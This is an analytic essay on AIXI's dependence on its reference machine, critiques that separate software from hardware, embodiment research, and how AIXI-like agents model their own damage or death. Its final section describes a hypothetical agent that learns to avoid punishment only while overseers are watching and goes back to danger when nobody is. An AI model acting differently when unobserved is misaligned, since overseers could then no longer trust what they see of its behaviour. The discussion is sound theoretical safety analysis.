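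If the agent departs from $\pi$, it expects no reward in the 91% case and at most the maximum reward of 1 in the 9% case, so departing is worth at most about 0.091. Following $\pi$ is worth whatever $\xi$ predicts for it, and as long as that is more than 0.1, AIXI's best action is the one that $\pi$ prescribes. AIXI could rule out the punishing environment by departing once and receiving any reward above 0, but it never departs.

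Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns an average reward of 1/3. This is well above 0.1, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior keeps following the policy, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average. AIXI learns to expect that two out of three of its guesses will earn nothing, but it still makes them because it expects to earn less by departing from the policy.

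An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this trap. When it expects the policy's next guess to fail, it loses almost nothing by guessing differently. Leike and Hutter remark that the threat of hell does not deter such an agent because it is too hedonistic.

Agents that look further ahead are vulnerable in many settings, and so are Bayesian agents other than AIXI. With a suitable prior, an agent choosing among slot machines will keep playing the same one as long as it pays something on average. Leike and Hutter note an important exception: a Bayesian agent eventually performs optimally if its planning horizon grows without limit and every environment under consideration lets it reach any state from any other.

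### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also construct a UTM that makes AIXI's behaviour arbitrary. Suppose the agent lives for $m$ cycles and each action is 0 or 1. The UTM reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. In each cycle where the mask has a 1, the UTM flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program.

For an agent that acts only once, each environment program now comes in two versions of equal length. If the original rewards action 1, the version with mask 0 does too, while the version with mask 1 rewards action 0. The two cancel out, so both actions have the same expected reward. Over $m$ cycles there are $2^m$ masks of equal weight, and the same cancellation makes every policy optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

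Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because every program for it is longer than $m$ bits. It also has to match the agent's lifetime, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can have a Legg-Hutter intelligence score almost as low as any policy's. The universal Turing machine that defines the score stays fixed, and the prior is built for a computable policy whose score is close to the lowest possible. AIXI then copies that policy for so long that the remaining, discounted rewards barely affect its score.

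One can also leave AIXI as it is and change how the score weights environments. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A similar choice of weights can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum score, including, as Leike and Hutter point out, the policy of doing nothing.

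Hutter's more modest claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. Suppose that a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment. At some point the two policies must choose different actions after the same history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for $\pi$'s action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose some actions at random.

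### Bennett's reading of the result

Bennett takes these results as a sign that the idea of intelligent software is flawed. In his notation, performance is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the program, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world. He quotes Leike and Hutter's remark that AIXI "is the most intelligent policy if it uses the same UTM", and treats the UTM as the interpreter. He concludes that performance depends on $f_2(f_1)$, so a claim about $f_1$ alone is "subjective".

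In the theorems, however, the UTM sets the weights in the agent's prior and in the score. It does not interpret the agent's program. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that choosing a UTM and choosing a weight for each environment produce exactly the same set of priors. Leike and Hutter define the dogmatic prior through weights, without describing a machine.

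Suppose two programmers each write an approximation to AIXI, one with an ordinary prior and one with a dogmatic prior, and run both on the same laptop. The programs behave differently because the prior is part of the program, and neither would change its behaviour on another laptop that executes the code correctly. In Bennett's notation, Leike and Hutter compare two programs $f_1$ with the interpreter held fixed, whereas Bennett's conclusion concerns one program with two interpreters. When Leike and Hutter keep AIXI fixed and change the score, they vary how much each possible world $f_3$ counts, again without changing the interpreter.

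Legg-Hutter intelligence is also a property of policies, not of program texts. A policy describes what a program does once it is interpreted, so the measure already applies to $f_2(f_1)$, as Bennett thinks it should.

Bennett is also wrong about two details. He says AIXI's Pareto optimality turned out to be a matter of interpretation, but AIXI is Pareto optimal on every UTM, and the problem is that every other policy is too. He also writes that in pure prediction a change of UTM "doesn't change which model is considered most plausible", but the invariance theorem only limits the number of errors, and Müller's two machines can rank hypotheses very differently until enough data have come in.

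The theorems support a weaker form of Bennett's conclusion. "AIXI" names a family of agents, some of them useless, and nobody can rank agents by Legg-Hutter intelligence without first deciding how much weight to give each environment. Leike and Hutter accept this and call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. But the problem would remain even if nobody had separated software from hardware, because comparing two complete robots by their average performance across possible worlds also requires a weight for each world. Bennett makes such a choice in his own theory when he treats all tasks as equally likely.

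To reach a conclusion about hardware, Bennett needs to show that the physical machine settles the prior or changes behaviour in some other way. The machine could settle the prior if a designer built a learner that preferred short programs in its processor's own instruction set. But the designer could also have the processor emulate a different machine and measure program length in that machine's instruction set. Although a program's effect depends on its interpreter, that gives no reason to doubt claims about a program whose interpreter everyone has agreed on. Leike and Hutter's theorems do not address whether physical computers differ in ways that no compiler can remove.

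### The search for a natural machine

If one UTM were the right one, the weights would no longer be arbitrary. Müller looked for a principled way to prefer natural machines. In his example, a bad machine can imitate a natural one after reading a single 1, but the natural machine can imitate the bad one only if it is given a particular million-bit string. He hoped that unnatural machines would generally be hard to imitate.

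To make this precise, he considered a universal machine that reads random bits. Each bit may turn it into a different machine, meaning that it treats the rest of its input as that machine would. Reading bits is therefore a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine was. Averaging over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give probabilities that did not depend on choosing any single machine.

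Müller proved that no such proportions exist. There is an endless series of universal machines, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the series forever without returning. He compares these machines to computer viruses because each imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller also argues, more generally, that any attempt to single out the right machine will run into an ambiguity of convention. Someone who describes the state of a gas as a string of bits can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first. Changing the convention only renames the states, but it can change which states have short descriptions. For every machine suited to one convention, there is a counterpart suited to the other. Müller's method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone still has to choose the set.

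It may still be possible to exclude the worst machines without finding the best. One proposal is to pick a reasonable reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. That would rule out the indifference prior for any agent with a long life, because running the reference machine's programs on the altered machine takes $m$ extra bits.

The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. In the same direction, its compiler needs at most $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ bits, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the policy, the reference machine and $\varepsilon$, but a policy such as doing nothing has a very short description. Adding 4 bits raises the limit on a predictor's mistakes by a small constant, but it can determine whether an agent ever tries anything new.

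A limit of 1 bit would force $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.5 in this construction, so the prior could hold AIXI only to policies that it expected to earn more than half the maximum. Leike and Hutter object that all such limits move the arbitrary choice from the UTM to the reference machine.

### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration. Because AIXI discounts future rewards, it has to start exploiting its knowledge early, while it still relies heavily on its prior. Orseau had already shown that such an agent can stop exploring under any universal prior. Once its strategy seems good enough, the agent no longer expects further experiments to be worthwhile, so it misses any improvement that becomes available later.

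Designers can add exploration by hand, as in Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013). With suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best possible performance tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the UTM. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result for Thompson sampling, which draws one environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, each draw has roughly a 9% chance of picking an environment other than the punishing one. Sooner or later the agent will depart from the prescribed policy, and if it still receives rewards, it can rule out the punishing environment for good.

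But if the threat is real, the agent discovers it in the same way. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Their measure of long-run success does not penalise this, because an agent caught in an inescapable trap is doing as well as any agent could from there.

Exploration can be wasteful even without traps. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, an ordinary Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 1 less than the best machine would have paid. Thompson sampling tries the other machines in search of the best, and on average it earns about 50 less than that maximum.

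How much an agent should explore depends on how common traps are and how much it could gain. Those are judgements about which environments are likely, and the prior was supposed to provide them.

### Two machines that do exactly the same thing

The thesis adds a bad prior aimed at AIXI*tl*, the bounded version of AIXI. Before AIXI*tl* runs a candidate program, it requires a proof that the program never overstates its policy's expected reward. It then follows the approved program with the highest estimate of that reward.

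Suppose the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The thesis defines an altered UTM that spends part of each cycle searching for a contradiction in those axioms. If it finds one, it outputs a promised reward of 2, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. Otherwise it behaves like the original. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and the two machines give the same output for every input.

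Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the impossible promise will never appear. AIXI*tl* therefore cannot approve any program with the altered machine, though it may have many policies to choose from with the original.

The two machines assign the same weights, so this failure comes from how the designer described the machine. Running AIXI*tl* on better hardware would not help. The thesis recommends a different approximation, which needs no proofs. Its choices approach AIXI's as its computing time increases, so it still has the problems of the dogmatic and indifference priors.

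## What hardware and bodies contribute to behaviour

Bennett's objection depends on examples of physical machines that make the same program behave differently, and the theorems about universal Turing machines do not provide any. Computer engineers work hard to prevent such differences and have mostly succeeded, but experimenters have found exceptions.

### How engineers separate programs from machines

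No two transistors are exactly alike, and their behaviour varies with temperature and electrical noise. Engineers design digital circuits to tolerate most of this variation. In one long-used family of chips, a circuit sending a 0 must output at most 0.4 volts, while the circuit receiving it must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. For a 1, the sender must output at least 2.4 volts and the receiver must accept anything above 2 volts. Noise of less than 0.4 volts therefore has no effect. The receiver then sends out a fresh signal, so errors do not build up from one circuit to the next the way they do in analogue circuits.

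A voltage also takes time to move between the two levels. Most digital chips have a clock that sets when circuits read their inputs, and designers space its ticks far enough apart for every voltage to settle first.

Some errors still get through, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory. The simplest protection is to store every bit three times and use the majority value. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in a million. Real memory uses codes that follow the same principle but need fewer extra bits.

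The instruction set lists the operations a processor offers and defines the result of each one. Processors from two manufacturers can have very different circuits and still run the same program if they share an instruction set. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) describes the instruction set as "the boundary between software and hardware". The weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts, are also bits, so anyone can copy them to another machine and check that the copy is exact.

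The strongest defence of the dualist model is that engineers have deliberately made differences in hardware irrelevant to a program's behaviour. In Bennett's notation, $f_2$ is the same function on every machine that follows the instruction set, so a theorist who describes an agent as a program can omit it without harm.

The defence covers only machines that work properly, and only the behaviour that the instruction set defines. Instruction sets rarely specify how long an operation takes, so a program that keeps a robot upright on one processor may let it fall over on a slower one, even though both processors compute the same numbers.

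### A circuit that depended on its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, built without the usual precautions. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. Each cell of the chip can act as a simple logic gate and connect to its four neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

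The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz from one of 10 kHz, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. The task would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while each wave lasts about 100,000 times longer.

Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design the circuit. It began with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, and was more likely to select those with high scores. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

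To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept every change that did no harm. Only 32 cells remained unfixed. Some of them had no path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A logic diagram leaves out such influences. Later attempts to reproduce the circuit in a digital simulation and with separate chips failed.

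The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C. When Thompson later heated it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones.

Thompson then loaded the final population of strings into a different region of the same chip. The string that was best in the old region scored about 7% lower, but another string came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, to favour strings that worked on all of them.

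Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, measured how much FPGAs of the same model differ. They designed a clockless oscillator by hand and loaded the same configuration onto four chips under the same room conditions. The oscillators ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. An ordinary digital design would hide these differences by waiting for the slowest cell.

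Thompson's circuit is better evidence for Bennett than the results about AIXI are. The same 1,800 bits produce different behaviour when different hardware interprets them. A compiler could not easily correct this, because the bits were selected for their effect on one piece of silicon, and no written specification captures that effect. But to get this result, Thompson had to abandon the methods engineers use to separate programs from machines.

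### One language model on several processors

Exact copies of a large language model can produce different text on different machines, even though they run on conventional digital hardware. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and in greedy decoding the program always picks the most probable one.

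The differences come from rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If a computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds to 1.

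Graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums among many circuits, and software libraries choose a division that suits the processor. The division can also change with the number of requests a server handles together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may share a batch with different requests each time, which changes the order of the additions. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

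Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. When one model with 7 billion weights ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format, its accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero. The BF16 figure is large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

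A tiny numerical change can alter the rest of a model's answer. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers then diverged further.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on four sets of problems using three types of GPU. Depending on the model and the set, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. They also compared runs on a single GPU, varying only the make-up of the batches. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, 6% to 25% of the comparisons differed, and in the other two none did. One model's standard prompt includes the date, so runs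 on different days had different inputs. They had to remove this difference, which is unrelated to hardware, before making the measurements.

They then fixed the order of additions in the calculations that make up most of the model's work, and avoided the GPUs' specialised matrix units, whose arithmetic varies between generations. In eleven of the twelve combinations, all three GPUs now produced identical text for every problem. In the twelfth, the text for one problem still differed because of a calculation they had not fixed, but the final answer was the same.

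These experiments support Bennett's claim that software alone does not determine behaviour, since a file of weights does not determine the text a model will produce. But the file is an incomplete program, because it does not specify the order in which to add the numbers. When Cooper and colleagues specified that order for most of the computation, almost all of the variation between machines disappeared, though the computation ran somewhat slower. Even without this correction, copies of a model usually differ much more in their wording than in their overall accuracy. Differences in wording matter more when a model controls something, because a single changed token could become a different command. Testing an agent on one type of GPU therefore does not guarantee that it will act the same way on another.

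### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the distinction between mortal and immortal computation in a 2022 paper about a new way to train neural networks. An immortal computation can run on any suitable machine, so the knowledge in its weights "does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). In a mortal computation, a device learns to use its own physical quirks, so what it learns is useful only on that device.

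Hinton expected that a great deal of energy could be saved by giving up the requirement that a program can outlive its hardware. A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching many transistors fully on or off. An analogue circuit can do it by applying a voltage to a conductor, because the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. Where several currents meet in a wire, they add up without extra circuitry. Such devices would not have to be identical, so they could also be cheaper to make. Hinton thought this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

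The main loss is the ability to copy what a device has learned. On digital hardware, many copies of a network can be trained on different data and the changes to their weights combined. Mortal devices cannot share weights because the same values would have different effects on each device. Backpropagation, the usual training method, is also hard to apply because it needs an accurate model of the calculation the network performed. To preserve a mortal device's knowledge, another device would have to learn to imitate its outputs, which is slower than copying a file and gives only an approximate result.

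*Mortal Computation* (2023) makes a stronger case for such devices, suggesting that artificial general intelligence may require them. It contrasts them with ordinary machine learning, where designers rely on being able to move a program from one machine to another.

Bennett uses Hinton's terms but concludes that immortal computations "do not exist and never have", unless there is a Platonic realm of pure mathematics. However, Bennett takes "immortal" to mean that a computation needs no hardware at all, whereas Hinton meant that it doesn't depend on any particular piece of hardware. Similarly, a novel can survive the loss of any one copy, but not the loss of every copy and everyone's memory of it.

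Immortal computations in Hinton's sense are very common. If a server fails, its owner can load the same weights onto another and get a model that behaves almost identically. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines a computation as immortal if it consists of operations from a shared reference, such as an instruction set, that a whole class of hardware can carry out. Like Hinton's, this definition does not require a Platonic realm.

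Thompson's circuit falls between the two sides of Hinton's distinction. A perfect copy of its configuration performed worse on another device, but the loss was small enough for further evolution to repair. How much a computation depends on its device is therefore partly a matter of degree.

### Legs that do a controller's work

A robot's behaviour also depends on its body, which Bennett's notation includes in $f_3$ along with the rest of the world. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that had knees and could walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and its length and weight distribution determine how long a step takes. Gravity replaces the energy lost when a foot hits the ground. After a small disturbance, the machine returns to its regular gait within a few steps.

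Steven Collins, Andy Ruina, Russ Tedrake and Martijn Wisse reported in 2005 that robots based on this design could walk on level ground with small motors. One of them, built at Cornell University, used about 0.2 joules of energy to carry each newton of its weight one metre, similar to what a walking person uses. The researchers estimated that Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot that controlled its joint angles continuously, used about 3.2 joules, or 16 times as much.

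Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" for a body's contribution to tasks that a controller would otherwise perform. In *Intelligence as Computation*, Brock (2024) thinks that the usual description of this contribution keeps a "shadow" of dualism because it sets the body against the brain. The brain is part of the body, and perception begins in the retina, which processes an image before sending signals onward. A computer chip also depends on its physical arrangement, so shape cannot distinguish the body's contribution from the controller's. Brock proposes distinguishing digital, analogue, mechanical and other forms of computation instead, and studying how they work together.

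Saying that a body computes requires a very broad idea of computation. A passive walker's leg lands in the right place because of its mass, its length and the slope. An engineer can explain this with mechanics, and it is not clear what calling it a computation adds.

The dualist model can also describe a passive walker by treating the legs as part of the environment and the distance travelled as the reward. A policy of doing nothing then earns a high reward, but we can learn very little about the policy from that reward, because the same policy would earn nothing with badly proportioned legs. A sophisticated controller might also perform worse than no controller. Bennett's complaint about scoring a program without its interpreter applies equally to scoring a controller without its body. The practical remedy is to test controllers on several bodies, or to judge the controller and body together.

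### Robots without a central model

In the 1980s many mobile robots used their sensors to build a map, planned a route on it and then followed the route. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead connected sensors to motors through many simple behaviours that ran at the same time. For example, one kept a robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. Some behaviours could override others.

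Bennett quotes Brooks's slogan, "The best model of the world is the world itself." Brooks's group built a robot called Herbert that collected drinks cans from offices. Herbert had no central plan for finding and carrying a can. Its arm started to search once its wheels had stopped, and its fingers closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between them. If a person placed a can in its hand, Herbert carried it away as if it had found the can itself.

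Brooks's robot Herbert is a counterexample to the idea that useful behaviour requires a detailed internal model, whereas AIXI cannot act without predictions from such models. But Brooks's behaviours ran on ordinary digital processors, and he could have copied them to another robot with the same sensors and motors, so his work gives no reason to reject the separation of software from hardware. The philosopher David Kirsh objected in 1991 that Brooks's approach suits tasks where the senses can supply the relevant facts. Planning next month's journey requires thinking about things that cannot be sensed at the time.

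The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar criticism of AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that people rely on practical skills that no list can capture. A tired person, for example, sees a chair as a place to sit. To put this understanding into rules, a programmer would have to explain how knees bend, why people get tired, when it is rude to sit down, and so on with no obvious end.

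Systems built from explicit rules struggled with common sense, as Dreyfus had predicted. Neural networks avoid part of his objection because they learn from examples. But Dreyfus later pointed out that any set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways. He argued that a network would extend them as people do only if it had human needs and a body like ours.

### Otto's notebook

Brooks and Dreyfus emphasised what an agent gains from its surroundings, while Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some of those surroundings can be part of the mind itself. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers its address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did before she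 recalled it. If the notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, it should not matter that the notebook is outside his skull.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a mind can depend closely on an object without the object being part of the mind. They also thought that the differences between a notebook and biological memory were too great to ignore. Clark and Chalmers acknowledged that not every tool counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook, for example, has to be constantly available, and he has to accept its contents without checking them.

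If Clark and Chalmers are right, the boundary between agent and environment need not be the skin. In Hutter's model, an agent's memory is on a private tape, whereas anyone could write in Otto's notebook. But their argument relies on functionalism, since a notebook can serve as memory only if memory's role matters more than its material. A person can therefore use it to argue against separating agent from environment while accepting that the same mind could run on different hardware.

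### Bodies and generalisation

Dreyfus's claim about human bodies raises the question of whether having a body helps an agent generalise, or use what it has learned in new situations. In 2021, Agrim Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of different bodies on learning in simulated creatures. An evolutionary algorithm changed the creatures' limbs, and each creature then learned to control its body from scratch. When given new tasks, creatures whose bodies had evolved on uneven terrain, where they also had to move an object, generally learned better than creatures whose bodies had evolved on flat ground, even though the learning algorithm was the same.

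The shape of a body can therefore make learning easier. However, these bodies and their surroundings were all simulated on conventional computers. The result is a reason to consider an agent's body when judging its intelligence, but not to think that the body must be made of a particular material, or even be physical.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines an embodied agent as one whose sensors, actuators and decision-making are part of the environment's state, so events in the environment can change them. Such an agent is mortal if it can enter a state it will never recover from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program that fails usually starts again from the beginning.

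Some researchers argue that a mortal agent has to keep its options open to survive for long. They measure this with "empowerment", the degree to which an agent's actions can influence the range of future states. A dead agent has no empowerment, because all its actions have the same result. To preserve its options in changing conditions, an agent needs to understand what causes what, and they expect this understanding to transfer to new situations better than habits learned for a single task.

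The weak point in this argument is that an agent may need such understanding without acquiring it. Insects are vulnerable and mortal, but many survive on fairly fixed routines and rapid reproduction. Danger can also discourage an agent from experiments that would teach it about causes. Christov-Moore and colleagues present their proposal as a framework for investigating these questions with reinforcement learning, and much of it could be tested in simulation. For example, they suggest a simulated agent that has to collect a resource to keep its eyesight.

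Language models are a difficult case for the view that general intelligence requires a body. They learn mainly from text and do not have to keep themselves alive. In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, a model with 4 billion weights correctly answered 93.9% of a set of school-level arithmetic problems and 87.2% of a harder set of mathematics problems. Some of these problems may have appeared in its training data, but language models can also follow new instructions and write programs for tasks their users have just made up. Dreyfus's prediction looks too strong, at least for tasks people can do in writing.

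Supporters of the embodied view can reply that people with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from. Their descriptions of chairs reflect the needs of creatures that get tired, so a model can learn how people generalise without sharing those needs. This is plausible, but it implies that a learner doesn't need a body if it can learn from others who have one.

A narrower version of the embodied view concerns agents that must act for long periods in the physical world, where they cannot undo some of their mistakes. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that current AI systems still generalise poorly in such open-ended settings. Success on written mathematics problems does not refute this claim. A better test would give two agents the same learning algorithm and tasks, but let the environment permanently damage only one of them. Comparing language models with animals would not settle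 the matter, because they differ in too many other ways.

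## Agents whose bodies, code and memory can be altered

An agent that can suffer permanent damage has to predict what would damage it. Several critics argue that AIXI could not do this, because it assumes that nothing in the world can affect its computation.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a robot controlled by AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. Some of AIXI's countless hypotheses predict a large reward for doing this, and AIXI might test one of them. A person would realise that the anvil would crush their brain, but AIXI cannot represent its own destruction because none of its hypotheses contains the computation that chooses its actions.

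Rob Bensinger developed the argument in a series of posts on LessWrong. He imagines that engineers obtain a computer powerful enough to run AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it picks up an anvil. Before dropping the anvil on its own hardware, AIXI compares the observations and rewards that might follow, without considering that it might stop receiving either.

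Bensinger argues that including programs that halt would not fix the problem, because they would get too little weight. Suppose two programs both predict everything AIXI has seen so far, but one has 20 extra bits of instructions that make it halt when an anvil fills the camera's view. That program gets $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the other's weight. More experience of the same kind never changes this ratio, because both programs fit it equally well.

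LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Bensinger and an imaginary defender of AIXI, extends this objection to a special symbol for death. The defender points out that a predictor given 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should predict 2 and then zeros forever, so it can predict an ending it has never seen. Bensinger's character agrees, but says that a robot's experiences before it walks off a cliff will not form such a tidy series, and that every run of bad luck in its past has eventually ended.

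The argument about program length is weaker than it looks, because a program can predict a robot's percepts by simulating the laboratory and returning whatever the robot's camera transmits. If an anvil smashes the camera in the simulation, the picture disappears without any special instruction about anvils. AIXI could also learn what a broken camera transmits by watching engineers break other cameras.

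### Damage as another environment

An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied to Bensinger that the agent does not need a concept of death. The specialist argued that, for choosing actions, an end to all percepts is equivalent to a blank observation and a fixed low reward repeated forever. AIXI can consider that possibility, and will avoid the anvil if it expects the anvil to cause that outcome. It might not know the anvil's effect before trying it, but the same is true of any learner.

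The specialist treats damage to AIXI's own chip in the same way. Suppose that after cycle 718 a fault swaps two commands, so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. AIXI will believe it chose "left" but will see the right arm move. An environment that swaps the two commands after cycle 718 is computable, so it is already among AIXI's hypotheses. The same applies to any computable change in the sensors. AIXI could not learn a change that followed no computable rule, but neither could any computable agent.

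Orseau gave a similar answer in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said a dualist agent can predict that an anvil will "kill" it if the agent's sensors and limbs are part of the environment and only its brain lies outside. It can foresee that it will no longer receive information or reward, or be able to act. This setup is safe as long as the brain never breaks or ages and is immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may start to compute differently from how it assumes it will.

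The specialist's reply stops working when AIXI loses memory. If a fault erases half of AIXI's memory, the robot will do whatever AIXI would do with the other half. AIXI is uncomputable, so there may be no computable rule that turns the actions it would have chosen with its full memory into the ones the robot now performs. Bensinger's character makes the same complaint when he says that AIXI always expects its future actions to follow from the memories it has now.

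### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's mathematics may already contain a representation of death. Some programs in its prior stop returning percepts, for example because they get stuck in an endless loop, and no general test can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. A distribution that allows this is called a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies:

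$$L_\nu = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here $\nu$ is the environment, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the latest action, and the sum covers every possible next percept $e$. If an action can lead to only two percepts, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the agent has a 0.2 chance of dying. A dead agent cannot act again, because its policy needs a new percept to return a new action.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Whether it avoids death therefore depends on whether its rewards for staying alive are positive or negative. If staying alive brings 0.6 per cycle, the agent avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.4 per cycle while death is still worth 0, so an agent that knows its environment will choose to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning,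 shifting every reward by the same amount would not change the best policy.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could exploit this effect. An agent with only negative rewards would want to destroy itself, and might do so once it became capable enough, before it could threaten anyone. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

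Their result answers the claim that AIXI has no hypothesis in which it dies, but they also show that AIXI learns badly about the danger of death, because only its death would show that the environment is dangerous, and it cannot learn from that. Suppose AIXI gives equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death in each cycle and the other is safe. Each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 20 cycles, AIXI assigns only about an 11% probability to the dangerous environment. If it is in that environment, it had only a 12% chance of surviving that long.

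Over time, AIXI's estimate of the risk from the actions it takes falls to zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that other actions are deadly. If one action is safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, an AIXI that expects the jump to be fatal never jumps, so it never collects misleading evidence that it would survive.

### Learning from near misses

People usually learn that cliffs are dangerous from the deaths of others, without falling themselves. Bensinger's character says that AIXI can't learn from others' deaths in this way. It could learn to predict other robots or people in great detail, but it would never conclude that it was one of them.

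The defender in the LessWrong Wiki dialogue suggests training AIXI instead. Engineers could lower its reward a little whenever it started to lift an anvil, and raise it as the robot backed away from a volcano. Bensinger's character replies that this teaches AIXI to predict what engineers consider dangerous. It would ignore any threat it expected them to overlook. It might also learn that punishments came only when somebody's hand was near the button, and go back to a cliff when nobody was watching. Engineers also cannot simply punish it for going near cliffs if its job is to rescue climbers.

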